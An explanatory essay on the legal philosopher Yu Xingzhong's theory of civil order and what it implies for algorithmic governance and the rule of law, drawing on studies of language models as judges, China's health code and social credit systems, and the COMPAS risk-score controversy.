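# Yu Xingzhong on algorithmic governance and the rule of law

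## Yu Xingzhong and his theory of law as a civil order

Yu Xingzhong (於兴中) is a Chinese legal philosopher who holds a chair in law at the University of Macau. He writes on legal theory, on the history of Chinese law and on artificial intelligence, and one idea joins these interests: law is only one of the ways in which people have ordered a civilization. That gives him an unusual starting point for a question which lawyers in many countries now ask. When officials and companies govern by means of software, can the rule of law survive? Yu has answered in pieces, across some thirty years of books, articles, newspaper columns and interviews, and a reader has to put the case together. (Yu Chengfeng, 余成峰, who also writes on law and AI, is a different scholar.)

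Two early jobs explain much of Yu's theory. According to a University of Macau profile, Yu was teaching English when he went to Australia in 1985 to translate Chinese material for the philosopher Eugene Kamenka and the legal scholar Alice Tay. Kamenka and Tay sorted the world's legal systems into a few large types, and Yu later developed a similar classification while disputing theirs. In 1988 he moved to Columbia Law School to help with research on the Great Qing Code, the statute book of China's last dynasty. Yu's curriculum vitae (2016) lists his 1995 Harvard doctoral dissertation as "A Theory of Civil Order". He held a chair in Chinese law at Cornell from 2012 to 2022 and then left for Macau, according to the University of Macau's *Xingzhong Yu* (2022). He began to explore AI for legal reasoning in 1994, before finishing his dissertation, and published an article on AI and defeasible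 reasoning (reasoning that holds until an exception defeats it) in 2005 and a book on digital literacy in 2022.

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to carry out a task. The tasks discussed here are mostly decisions about people, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant or how long a sentence a judge should consider. Algorithmic governance is the use of software, by a state or a private platform, to steer people's conduct or make official decisions. In an algorithmic society, algorithms make or shape many of the decisions that affect people's lives.

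The rule of law is the ideal that public, general and contestable law binds rulers as well as their subjects. Rule by law, under which a government uses law as a tool without being bound by it, is much easier to achieve. Orts makes the same distinction in *The Rule of Law in China*, between law as an instrument of government and the rule of law as a normative and political theory. The legal philosopher Thomas Adams, in conversation with Xiaobo Zhai in the Macau Journal of Global Legal Studies (2024), considers a government with a power of detention that no court may review. He thinks the rule of law has failed there even if the officials happen to behave lawfully, because nobody can use the law to control them. Zhai adds that some theorists, including Martin Krygier and Gerald Postema, want the ideal to restrain private power too, which matters once platforms do part of the governing.

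### What a civil order consists of

"Civil order" is Yu's English for 文明秩序. Hu Qida (胡起达, 2015), who reviewed Yu's book *Rule of Law East and West* (法治东西) for a Shanghai newspaper, explains it as the basic framework for ordinary life that people need to manage their relations with one another, themselves, society and nature. The term does not refer to public order maintained by police. A civil order is narrower than a civilization, which includes everything from state institutions to everyday life in the market streets.

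Yu says a civil order has four main components: concepts that nearly everyone accepts, institutions that embody those concepts, an authority that settles contradictions between concepts and conflicts between institutions, and a shared consciousness of order. In a modern Western state, these could be the concept of a right, the court in which a person claims it, the constitution as the final authority, and the citizen's habit of thinking "they can't do that to me".

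In the Macau Journal of Global Legal Studies, Yu distinguishes four states of a civil order. Orderliness is the normal state, in which the parts of the framework agree with each other and with daily routine. In disorder, some part malfunctions but the main body holds, which Yu illustrates with the sequence 14235, still recognizable as a disturbed 12345. Orderlessness is a worse state in which people dispute the ultimate authority, basic values break down, institutions conflict, and only the routines shaped by the old framework continue. Chaos is the war of all against all, and it ends the civil order. The distinction between disorder and orderlessness is useful because a society can keep its habits for some time after it has lost the framework that gave them their point.

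According to Hu, Yu describes three kinds of civil order. In a legal order, law plays the leading role in social, political and economic life, legal authority is supreme, and people have a strong sense of their rights. The examples are modern Western Europe and the United States. A moral order grows out of networks of personal relationships. Its authorities care more about cultivating character than about texts and institutions, and its members take pride in harmony and are ashamed to go to court. Traditional China is the model. In a religious order, authority belongs to God and God's representatives on earth, and people attend to both sacred text and its interpreters and find meaning in life by obeying the divine will. Yu's examples are mainly Islamic countries.

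Yu's three orders are based on the idea that different capacities in human nature give rise to different ways of living together. Yu called his 2005 essay in English "Human Faculties and Human Societies", with the subtitle "a Three Dimensional Cultural Epistemology"; an essay from a few years earlier has only two dimensions in its title. In his 2024 article on Chinese legal tradition in the Macau Journal of Global Legal Studies, he describes law as a manifestation of "the human faculty of the mind".

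The rest of the pairing has to be inferred. Yu is writing a book about the philosophy of the heart, which the University of Macau describes as an attempt to imagine a social framework that nurtures emotional needs. The heart therefore seems to correspond to the moral order, and some capacity for the sacred would have to support the religious one. The English vocabulary doesn't make this inference safer, because in the same profile Yu praises the power of "the human mind" in a sense that seems to include empathy and morality. Yu clearly holds that law expresses part of a human being, so a society organized entirely around it would neglect the other parts.

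### Why the rule of law is not the whole of a good society

Yu thinks present-day China has left the moral order without arriving at a legal one, and he calls the condition in between state legalism (国家法制主义). As Hu summarizes it, a state in this condition governs by legal means, unlike the older personal rule that worked through moral instruction, religious belief or the ruler's charisma. But the state is also the only legitimate source of law, and it makes, interprets and enforces that law itself. Law serves the state's political and economic needs and does not yet limit the government effectively. Courts are ordinary government offices that handle disputes, and judges are ordinary civil servants. This account of China rules out reading Yu's theory as an excuse for governments that dislike legal limits.

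State legalism is close to rule by law, but it also includes an explanation of how a country gets there. Yu's *State Legalism and the Public/Private Divide in Chinese Legal Development* gives a historical example. In the early People's Republic, legal scholars rejected the distinction between public and private as bourgeois law. After the reforms of the late 1970s, a growing private sector sought legal recognition, and the distinction was accepted, reluctantly at first and then fully, with new justifications. Hu asks whether state legalism is a stage on the road to the rule of law, a lasting peculiarity or a distortion produced by borrowing, and leaves the question open.

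Yu's newspaper columns support legal limits on government. The columns he lists for the Chinese edition of the *Wall Street Journal* include "Having Rules Does Not Mean Having the Law" (2012) and a 2013 column whose title describes constitutional review as the beginning of a modern society. The first title applies to algorithmic governance as a whole, because a government can multiply rules, which software makes very easy, without being bound by any of them.

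Other titles suggest reservations about the rule of law. In 2002 Yu wrote "Is the Rule of Law the Most Ideal Option for Mankind?", and in 2013 he wrote "Toward and Beyond the Rule of Law" for the magazine *Caijing*. In light of his theory of civil orders, "toward" and "beyond" are compatible, because societies that lack the rule of law should want it and societies that have it should notice what it leaves out. In the University of Macau profile, Yu describes the modern West, and the contemporary world generally, as a culture in which rationality, rules and individual rights predominate. Ancient China also had rules but gave more weight to *guanxi* (关系), the ties between people. He admits that the word often suggests favouritism and string-pulling, but he uses it for the emotional bond between relatives or friends. He thinks that a society under the rule of law needs such bonds more as it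 grows more rational.

Yu also holds that moral principles are the foundation of law. His example is a man who killed his grandfather to inherit the estate. Yu says the letter of the law allowed the killer to inherit, but most people thought that wrong, and a judge stopped it by applying a principle against unjust enrichment. The facts match *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case made famous by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose last book Yu translated into Chinese. The case may support Yu's view less than he wants, because Dworkin used it to show that law already contains principles alongside its rules. If that is right, the judge corrected the rule using the law itself and did not need to bring in morality from outside. On either reading, someone had to recognize that the rule gave an intolerable result and have the authority to say so.

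Guanxi poses a harder difficulty. Under the rule of law, officials must treat a stranger and a cousin alike, but guanxi, even in its warm sense, is a reason to treat them differently. Yu wants a balance between law and morality, but the profile gives no principle for striking it. One could reasonably argue that personal ties belong in family life, in mediation or in the way an official listens, and should not influence who wins. But this concedes that the legal order has to take precedence in the courtroom.

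### Normative dualism

*Normative Dualism* (Yu, 2024), Yu's fullest recent statement about China, describes a practice more than three thousand years old that keeps law secondary. Rulers maintain order with one or more systems of norms and punish disorder with another. In the West, he argues, a single coercive system, whether religion or law, has done both. Chinese rulers maintained order with *li* (礼), the rules of propriety for how people should behave in their station, and used *xing* (刑), punishment, against disorder. Li grew out of sacrifices to heaven and the ancestors and became a code of conduct for aristocrats, while law grew out of punishment, and punishment out of war.

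The theory is based on a saying of Confucius in the *Analects*, which Yu quotes in the Macau Journal of Global Legal Studies. It holds that people become cunning and shameless when a ruler leads them by political manoeuvre and restrains them by punishment, but acquire a sense of shame and take part when he leads them by virtue and restrains them by ritual. Yu draws four instruments of government from this saying and ranks them using the *Family Sayings of Confucius*. Virtue comes first, then propriety, then "government manoeuvres" (policies, strategies, short-term orders), and finally punishment, for those on whom everything else has failed. Scholars long regarded the *Family Sayings* as apocryphal, which makes it a questionable source for the ranking, though Yu points to archaeological discoveries that have improved its standing.

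Yu traces the pattern to a habit of looking for balance between paired opposites. The Han dynasty scholar Dong Zhongshu assigned virtue to *yang*, the bright and positive force, and punishment to *yin*, the dark one, with government by virtue in spring and summer and punishments in autumn and winter. Dualism could last because neither force is supposed to defeat the other, and nobody expected law to replace li.

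The scheme also explains why local administrators tried cases in imperial China. If punishment is merely the lowest tool of good government, a separate judiciary to administer it makes little sense. People placed their hopes in upright officials, whom they called "Blue Heaven", and showed little interest in procedure. Yu tells of a Tang dynasty mother who sued her only son for neglecting his duty to her. The law prescribed death or life imprisonment, either of which would have left her with nobody to look after her. The judge sentenced the son to imprisonment in his own home, to serve his mother. It is a lovely decision, but it depended entirely on which judge heard the case. Yu recognizes this, writing that the Chinese "gambled their stake of justice" on upright officials.

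Yu argues that dualism still shapes Chinese governance. China has more than 3,000 courts, more than 200,000 judges and over 600 law schools, but he says it has not become a state under the rule of law because policies and administrative measures have taken the place of law. He also credits government manoeuvres with the role in China's economic growth that law played in Western economies. This is the weakest part of his argument. Early in the article, Yu says that the reforms and revolutions of the early twentieth century cut the Chinese legal tradition short, yet his argument requires dualism, the tradition's deepest feature, to have survived them intact. He offers little historical evidence of continuity between the empire and the present. A ruling party might prefer flexible policy to binding law for reasons unrelated to Confucianism.

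Still, the distinction between maintaining order and punishing disorder is useful, whatever its age. Yu does not apply it to software in this article, but it would place a system that scores, ranks, nudges or grants access from day to day among the government manoeuvres. Such a system controls behaviour before any offence takes place, so law concerned mainly with offences would hardly apply to it.

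### Do civilizations divide this way?

Yu complains that Marx, Weber, Kamenka and Tay, and others force China into categories made elsewhere, "cutting the feet to fit the shoes". A critic can make the same complaint about Yu's own grand model of three orders resting on distinct human faculties, since it is not obvious that China fits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Chinese Philosophy*, traditional Chinese thinkers did not separate knowledge from moral content or from social practice. The word *xin* (心) covers both heart and mind. Classifying their civilization by which of two faculties it rests on therefore applies a division they did not make.

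The historical objection is more serious. In *国家的刑法与社会的民法* ("The state's criminal law and society's civil law"), the economist Zhang Weiying and the law professor Deng Feng, 张 and 邓 (2020), consider the same pair, li and punishment, and argue that both were law. Rules differ, they say, in how they form and who enforces them, and the state may monopolize either function or leave it to society. Imperial China had a criminal law that the state enforced and a civil law, li, that families and communities enforced. Li allocated entitlements in advance, according to rank, and punishment came afterwards. If they are right, China was a "non-legal civil order" only if law means state law.

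Jérôme Bourgon, a French historian of Chinese law who publishes in Chinese as 鞏濤, objects from the opposite side. 鞏 (2025), in *「當然屬於專制，但卻是各類型專制中最好的一種」（孟德斯鳩）*, rejects the view that China had discipline and order but no true law. The title borrows Montesquieu's remark about the best kind of despotism. Law has been an instrument of rule throughout world history, he argues, and its alliance with democratic ideals is recent and far from pure. The early empires wrote precise, itemized statutes and used them to command and manage officials, not just to punish disorder.

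*Normative Dualism* does not answer either objection, but it has material for an answer. Yu concedes there that virtue, ritual, manoeuvre and punishment each contain elements of what Westerners call law, religion and morality. He also notes that the Tang Code dealt with marriage, granaries and administration, though by attaching penalties. Hu describes the legal order as the one in which legal authority stands highest, so a moral order may have plenty of law, provided that law gives way to morality when the two conflict. On this reading, the three orders differ in emphasis, and every society draws on all the faculties.

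That version is much easier to defend, but Yu has to give up his more striking claim, that the Chinese "kept a good order without law", and the faculties become somewhat less important to his theory. If a legal order is distinguished by law's final authority, the question about software becomes whether a person can appeal from the code to a law that binds whoever runs it. It then matters little that code resembles law, though code would look like a purer form of law if legal order were simply the work of the mind, since code consists only of explicit rules and inference.

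## Code and algorithmic rules compared with law

Yu comes closest to comparing software with law in his slides for a 2019 talk, *Algorithms and Social Injustice*. Under the heading "Policy and legal supervision", he lists data-driven regulation and code-driven regulation without defining either, and puts "algorithmic regulation" in brackets after the second. He probably took the two terms from *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) by Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar and philosopher of technology. This is not certain, because his slides do not cite her and her title uses "algorithmic regulation" for both kinds.

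*How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* adopts Hildebrandt's distinction between code-driven and data-driven regulation. In code-driven regulation, someone writes a rule in advance as software, in the form "if this, then that", and the program applies it to every case. One example is a device that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit. The paper describes code-driven systems as simple or complex decision trees. In data-driven regulation, engineers train a system on past data, and the patterns it extracts replace the instructions that a legal expert would have given. Scores for the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend are usually data-driven. Many systems combine the two. For example, a bank may train a model to score applicants and then write a line of code that refuses everyone below a certain score.

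### How an algorithmic rule governs

A legislature debates a statute and publishes it in words people can read before they act. A judge or an official decides whether those words fit the facts. People can break the statute and face the consequences, and anyone it affects can argue in court that the official misread it or that it is invalid. Software changes each of these steps, though not always as much as its admirers and critics suppose.

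The first change is who writes the rule. UK financial regulators have experimented with turning their rulebooks into machine-executable code, partly because they believe this will remove the need for human interpretation. Georgosouli (2023), in *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK*, objects that only part of a rulebook translates into code and that machines are poor at reasoning by analogy. If a rule requires a firm to treat customers "fairly", a programmer makes part of the law by choosing the measurable substitute for fairness that the program needs to run.

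Hildebrandt describes the same shift from the official's side in *From Text-Driven Law to Automated Regulation* (2019), slides from her research project COHUBICOL. She argues that the principle of legality requires front-line officials to have some power to decide, for which they remain accountable. Automated decision-making moves that power to the system's developer, whom the citizen never meets. On a private platform, the owner holds that power. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, taught lawyers a quarter of a century ago that "code is law". According to Nishant Dilip Sharma's review of Hu Ling's *Digital Architecture and Law* (2024), Hu asks whom code is law for and answers that it serves the technology companies that own the infrastructure.

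Application also changes, because a rule may take effect without anyone applying it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, people in China had to carry a colour-coded badge on their phones, and the colour determined whether they could use public transport, enter a hospital or move between neighbourhoods. In *Rule by Algorithm*, Michelle Miao, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that this health code combined norm and enforcement in a single automated act. Someone ordered to stay at home by a police officer could in principle have asked a court to review the order, but when the colour changed on a screen, there was no order to review.

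Yu Chengfeng's *法律的"死亡"* ("The 'death' of law", 2018) describes a progression in how rules prevent disobedience. Ordinary law works on people who dare not break it. Code embedded in a self-driving car makes people unable to break the law, because the vehicle will not speed. With a smart contract, a program that carries out a transaction once its conditions are met, people have no need to break the law. When code prevents violations, people lose the ability to break a rule for a good reason. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital can break an ordinary speed limit and explain herself to a magistrate afterwards, but a speed limiter would stop her from speeding.

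People often evade algorithms. Qiu Yaokun (邱遥堃, 2023), in *The Evasion of Algorithm and Its Regulation*, finds three strategies: staying out of the system's reach, adjusting one's conduct until it satisfies the system, and confusing whoever runs it. Qiu argues that evasion persists because software is bad at weighing interests in marginal cases, and nobody can turn every legal standard into a precise rule. Most people still comply. Qiu thinks the minority who don't are useful because they limit algorithmic power, and advises regulators to close the simple loopholes and tolerate the complicated ones. This advice is sensible policy, but evasion is a poor substitute for a right of appeal because it helps only the evader and leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else.

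Law and code differ most in how open they are to contestation. Hildebrandt traces the contestability of modern law to writing and print in her COHUBICOL slides. Once a text circulates apart from its author, readers can disagree about its meaning, and lawyers do so professionally. A program, however, runs on one reading. People can dispute that reading only if they know what it is, and in *A Philosophy of Technology for Law* (2021) Hildebrandt asks how citizens, legislators and courts can know that the code does what its makers claim.

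Code-driven and data-driven rules therefore strain the rule of law in different ways. A code-driven rule is fixed and general, and a government could publish it, so it may be better than a tired official at treating like cases alike. However, it lacks room for judgement and argument. A data-driven system shares this weakness and is also less public and general, because there is no text to read in advance and new data may change the pattern. *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making* (2018) identifies friction between such systems and law as a normative, a causative and a moral enterprise. A lender's model shows the first two. It bases its predictions on what people like the applicant have done, which is different from what anyone ought to do, and it may rely on a postcode that correlates with default without causing it.

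Hildebrandt asks whether systems that predict judgments from data should count as law or only as regulation. Regulation in the broad sense can use whatever changes behaviour, while law also gives the people subject to it standing to argue. Her remedy, "agonistic machine learning", would require developers, lawyers and the people subject to a system to build adversarial questioning back into its architecture. Someone with authority would still need to rule on the challenges.

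### Exceptions nobody wrote down

Yu had approached the problem through logic in his 2005 article, "Artificial Intelligence, Defeasible Reasoning and Law", at a time when computer scientists were actively studying the subject. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Argumentation*, describe a popular view that AI can only help lawyers by deducing consequences from stated facts and rules, and they understand why it leaves lawyers sceptical. Someone must first turn a client's story into facts. The rules also have exceptions and conflict with one another, which Li, Lei and colleagues (2024) give as the main reason legal conclusions need justifying.

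Classical logic handles exceptions badly because it is monotonic: if a set of premises Γ proves a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any further premise still proves φ. New information can never take a conclusion away. Defeasible reasoning gives up that property. A simple version for wills needs two rules and a ranking:

- R1: if a valid will names X and the testator has died, then X inherits.
- R2: if X murdered the testator, then X does not inherit.
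- R2 outranks R1.

Given only the will and the death, the system concludes that X inherits. Add the murder, and R2 defeats the earlier conclusion.

The inheritance case from Yu's interview depends on such an exception. It matches *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which Francis Palmer's will left small legacies to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, aged sixteen, poisoned his grandfather, apparently because he feared the will would be changed. The daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting.

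A program containing only R1 would give Elmer the estate. If the clerk entered the murder, the output would stay the same, because no rule in the program mentions murder. Defeasible logic would not help either, because it lets R2 defeat R1 only once somebody has written R2, and in New York in 1889 nobody had. The statute on wills covered how a testator could make or revoke a will but did not mention heirs who kill.

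Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority, gave two grounds for reading an exception into the statute. He argued that the legislators could not have intended a murderer to benefit, and would have said so had they thought of it. He also held that fundamental maxims of the common law control the operation of all statutes, including the maxims that "no one shall be permitted to profit by his own fraud" or acquire property by his own crime. Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. He argued that the legislature had specified exactly how a will loses its force, and that a court had no power to add another way. He also argued that the criminal law had already punished Elmer, and that taking the property would add a punishment that no statute provided.

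The program's output agrees with Gray's dissent, but only because the program's author did not anticipate poisoning. Gray had good reasons for his view. He was defending the citizen's right to know the penalties in advance, which the rule of law itself requires.

Yu's label for the principle, "unjust enrichment", does not quite match the judgment. Earl relied on the maxim against profiting from one's own wrong to hold that Elmer did not acquire the property by the will at all. Unjust enrichment belongs to a different explanation, which the Harvard scholar James Barr Ames defended in the 1890s. On his account, the killer does take legal title, but a court then compels him to hold the property for those who should have had it. If an automated system awarded the killer the property, Earl's approach would treat the output as wrong and require someone to correct the rule. Ames's approach would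 let the land registry record the killer as owner, provided that a court had the power to take the benefit away.

Hildebrandt concedes that code may be able to reason defeasibly, but asks whether it can "argue with us". Feng Mingkun (封明坤, 2026) tries to meet that demand in a paper from Yu's faculty at Macau, *法律人工智能的論證功能與模型建構* ("Argumentative functions and model building in legal AI"). Feng gives legal argument three functions: justifying a conclusion, rebutting the other side and persuading an audience. Systems built on formal logic perform only the first. Feng would keep explicit symbolic rules rather than use neural networks meant to "think like a judge", and would use informal logic and defeasibility to model argument as dialogue. Such a system could set out the exchange between Earl and Gray rather well. But they agreed about the facts and the wording of the statute and disagreed about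 whether a court may add an exception, and modelling their dialogue does not settle which of them has the authority to end it.

### Language models as judges

In the same interview, published by the University of Macau in 2023, Yu said that AI was making significant progress in checking compliance, drafting contracts and predicting sentences. But he said it lacked the moral considerations that judges and lawyers rely on, and that current technology could not understand the complexities of human moral reasoning. Large language models had only just come into wide use at the time. Several teams have since tested them on judges' work, and the results suggest that the weakness Yu identified is real but narrower than he described.

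Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in an international war crimes case and varies whether the description of the defendant is sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agrees with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students showed the same pattern, while the judges showed the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none succeeded.

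In a later experiment on which of several jurisdictions' laws should govern a dispute, the human judges were inconsistent and made some factual and legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner described both experiments in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He sees the models' consistency as a possible weakness, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. The question is fair for the war crimes case, but less so for the choice-of-law experiment, because the judges there got some of the facts and law wrong.

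*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) bears most directly on Yu's claim. Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total. In each experiment, a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. People balanced the two, but the models largely disregarded justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when instructed to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Prompts to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made the models somewhat less formalistic, but they stayed far more rigid than the humans.

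These models could produce decisions based on justice when told to, but they failed when they had to decide for themselves how far a rule should give way, as the *Riggs* court had to. *Riggs* itself would be a poor test today, because the case and its principle will appear many times in the training data of any model trained on legal writing. A fairer test would use an injustice for which no court has yet made an exception. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* raises the related worry that automated judging will weaken law as a way for society to improve its moral perception. Katz and Zamir's findings give that worry some support, at least for a court that tells its model only to follow the law.

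Other results suggest that models may not be consistent formalists. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal texts and found that changing the format of a question could lead them to very different conclusions. Their agreement with human judgments was weak to moderate. Katz and Zamir found much less random variation in models than in people, but this does little to help a litigant if the way a clerk phrases the question can change the result.

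Models also differ. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract for a better offer when damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. This was advice to a party, not a judgment, but a court system that chose one of these models would also be choosing a view of how much a promise matters, probably without any legislature having discussed it.

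The strongest evidence in favour of language models concerns sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges did. This benchmark favours the models, because individual judges vary around their own average, and a system that tends towards middling sentences will land near it. Even so, a defendant whose sentence depends on which judge is sitting has a real grievance, which software could reduce. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for two human biases, the tendency to see victims as more moral than other people and the tendency to let prestige influence unrelated judgments, and reports that the models did modestly better than human benchmarks.

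Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced, so their numbers may not hold for newer ones. Posner raised an institutional objection that better moral reasoning in a model would not resolve. He said that in a close case he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". He is asking for someone who holds an office and has to face the criticism.

### A rival order or a tool

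If software can govern conduct with so little help from courts, it might be a new kind of order that competes with law, or just another tool used by people who are still subject to law. In his 2019 slides, Yu leans towards the second view without stating it. He places code-driven and data-driven regulation under legal supervision, and his remedies include algorithmic accountability, rights over data and stronger awareness of consumer rights, all of which presuppose a legal order above the software. But he also describes a "paradigm shift" that creates legal relations existing law cannot handle, and concludes that algorithmic society raises civilization to another level while possibly dehumanizing it.

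Miao makes the best case that code is displacing law, which stays on the books but matters less. She proposes setting aside the long debate over whether China is moving towards the rule of law and asking whether law is still the state's main instrument. Her second example, the social credit framework, consists of local and departmental systems that reward well-rated citizens and businesses with faster approvals and better credit, and exclude badly rated ones from government contracts. She argues that such systems give rulers three advantages. Software carries out the centre's orders without local officials reinterpreting them. It can adjust rewards and penalties continuously, whereas law can only permit, prohibit or require. It also looks neutral, because a red code looks like data even when it has the same effect as a law against travel, which everyone would recognize as a political act.

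The health code fits this argument better than social credit does, but it was an emergency measure, and emergencies have long loosened legal limits. Social credit has lasted longer, but the Supreme People's Court runs its best-known blacklist, which names people who have defied court judgments, so that part of the system uses technology to enforce court decisions.

Following the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Yu Chengfeng argues that law's core function is to keep normative expectations stable. When someone breaks a contract, the law still holds that they should have performed it, rather than learning from the breach that contracts are unreliable. Yu Chengfeng calls this "deep non-learning", in contrast to deep learning, and thinks societies needed it because fully investigating every dispute would have taken too many resources. Legislatures do learn, but slowly and at intervals. He argues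 that as computing becomes cheap, a system can adjust its rules to each person and situation at once, the interval shrinks towards nothing, and law "dies". He adds that much modern freedom has depended on inefficient regulation, because the law left alone what it could not reach.

Yu Chengfeng's larger argument conflates the two kinds of regulation that Hildebrandt separates. He treats blockchains and smart contracts as learning technologies, but a smart contract carries out fixed conditions and is worse at learning than any court. His thesis fits data-driven systems much better, though even there someone must decide what the system should aim at, a normative choice that no amount of data can settle. He also leaves room for law to survive. He writes that principles such as equality and privacy can check the drive for efficiency as long as constitutions and rights still function, and in a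 2019 article he urges China to redesign its legal strategy, which suggests he does not think law is already dead.

Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, reject the idea that technology and law are opponents. They argue that algorithms are tools through which people exercise power, and become a form of power only when joined to human purposes. When a public agency uses an algorithm, the law should constrain the agency's power and not just require inspection of the technology. Procedural safeguards alone are too narrow for this. An engineer can make a surveillance system accurate and transparent but cannot say which street corner the police should watch. Sun and Xiao recognize serious risks to human rights but think digital power can also make up for limitations of human law and strengthen the rule of law.

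Miao's first advantage shows why their optimism needs one qualification. Software that stops a local official from bending a rule is often a gain in legality for the person facing that official, but it can bind subordinates more tightly to the centre while leaving the centre itself unbound. Smuha (2024) names this danger in the title of a chapter on public authorities in the European Union, *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*.

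Yu's theory of civil order can be used to test the rival claims, though his slides do not apply it this way. Algorithmic governance has the beginnings of three of his four components: concepts, institutions and a shared consciousness of order. Scores and risk ratings are familiar concepts, platforms and scoring agencies apply them, and the people in Qiu's study who adjust their conduct to satisfy a system have started to think in its terms. But it lacks the fourth, a final authority of its own. If a bank's model rates someone trustworthy and a city's system rates the same person untrustworthy, a company, an official or a court has to decide which rating prevails, because the software cannot. By this test, software is not yet a fourth civil order beside the legal, moral and religious ones, but it doesn't automatically belong to the legal one either. In Miao's account of the health code, the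 executive was the authority behind the software, and people whose codes turned red had no court to turn to.

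## Opaque decisions, rights and human agency

A right of appeal is of little use to someone who cannot find out why a decision went against her. Yu took up this problem in his 2019 talk at Singapore Management University. SMU's *Xingzhong Yu on Algorithms and Social Injustice* (2019) summarizes the talk, and his slides, *Algorithms and Social Injustice*, cover the harms algorithms cause, then the reasons for those harms, and then the remedies.

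Most of the harms Yu lists come from other people's books. Virginia Eubanks wrote that automated welfare decisions create a "digital poorhouse", which perpetuates old moral judgements about the poor. Safiya Noble argued that a few search engines with commercial interests produce results that favour white people. Franklin Foer called his book about the big internet companies *World Without Mind*, which Yu expanded in his heading to "World without mind, or heart or soul". The three nouns look very much like the three human faculties behind Yu's civil orders, though he does not make the connection on the slide.

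The synopsis lists "opaqueness in decision-making process" first among the causes, followed by data monopoly, human biases, the dark side of human nature, constant change and inadequate legal regulation. The list mixes factors that help explain how an injustice gets into a system, such as designers' biases, with factors that mostly explain why it stays there, such as opacity. Yu's slides also suggest that people tolerate opacity because they think its economic benefits justify it.

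### What a black box takes away

Yu borrows two meanings of "black box" from Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society*. One is an aeroplane's flight recorder, and the other is a system in which nobody can tell how input becomes output. The first is close to a remedy for the second, since investigators use flight recorders to find out what went wrong.

Requiring an official to give a reason for a decision protects people in ways that a bare score does not. The person affected learns which fact or rule to dispute, a higher court can check the reason against the law, and the official will find it awkward to decide the next similar case differently.

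*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organization ProPublica, describes the case of Paul Zilly, whom a Wisconsin court convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. After seeing that COMPAS, a commercial program, scored Zilly as a high risk for future violence, the judge threw out the agreement and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had helped to create COMPAS, testified for the defence that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not seen the score.

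Zilly's appeal partly succeeded because the program's creator came to court and the judge was candid about his reasoning. Few defendants can count on either. It was also hard to assign responsibility. The judge could point to the score, the company could say that sentencing was the judge's job, and the state's corrections department had brought the score into sentencing.

Opacity can also hide simple mistakes. James Rivelli, a Florida man with a long criminal record, was surprised to score only 3 out of 10. He had spent five years in prison in Massachusetts and guessed that Florida had not counted it. A defendant whose score was too high for a similar reason would have the same trouble finding out.

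Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that the use of a score with a secret formula at his sentencing violated his right to due process. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and required that they receive a written warning about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its formula. The warning doesn't give defendants anything they can use to challenge the score.

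COMPAS was opaque because its owner kept the calculations secret, whereas some neural networks are opaque even to their own engineers. Researchers have since shown, using the same Florida data and other datasets, that simple models based on age and past offences predict reoffending as well as black-box models do, so courts need not choose between accuracy and openness when making these predictions.

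### The COMPAS study

Yu's main example is ProPublica's study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The study covers one product in one county more than a decade ago, and is now mostly of historical importance. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, with an error rate of about 4% in a sample of 400. Then they checked whether each person faced a new charge within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. They had two full years of information for 7,214 people, which is the "more than 7,000" on Yu's slide.

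COMPAS gave each person a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending. Of the people marked as higher risk in this way, 61% reoffended. For violent crime the figure was 20%, which is the result Yu quotes. That figure is weaker evidence against COMPAS than it looks, because violent reoffending was uncommon, and when an outcome is rare even a useful warning will usually be a false alarm. A "medium" score is also hardly a prediction of violence. The figure does show that a judge would be wrong to read such a score as a forecast about an individual defendant.

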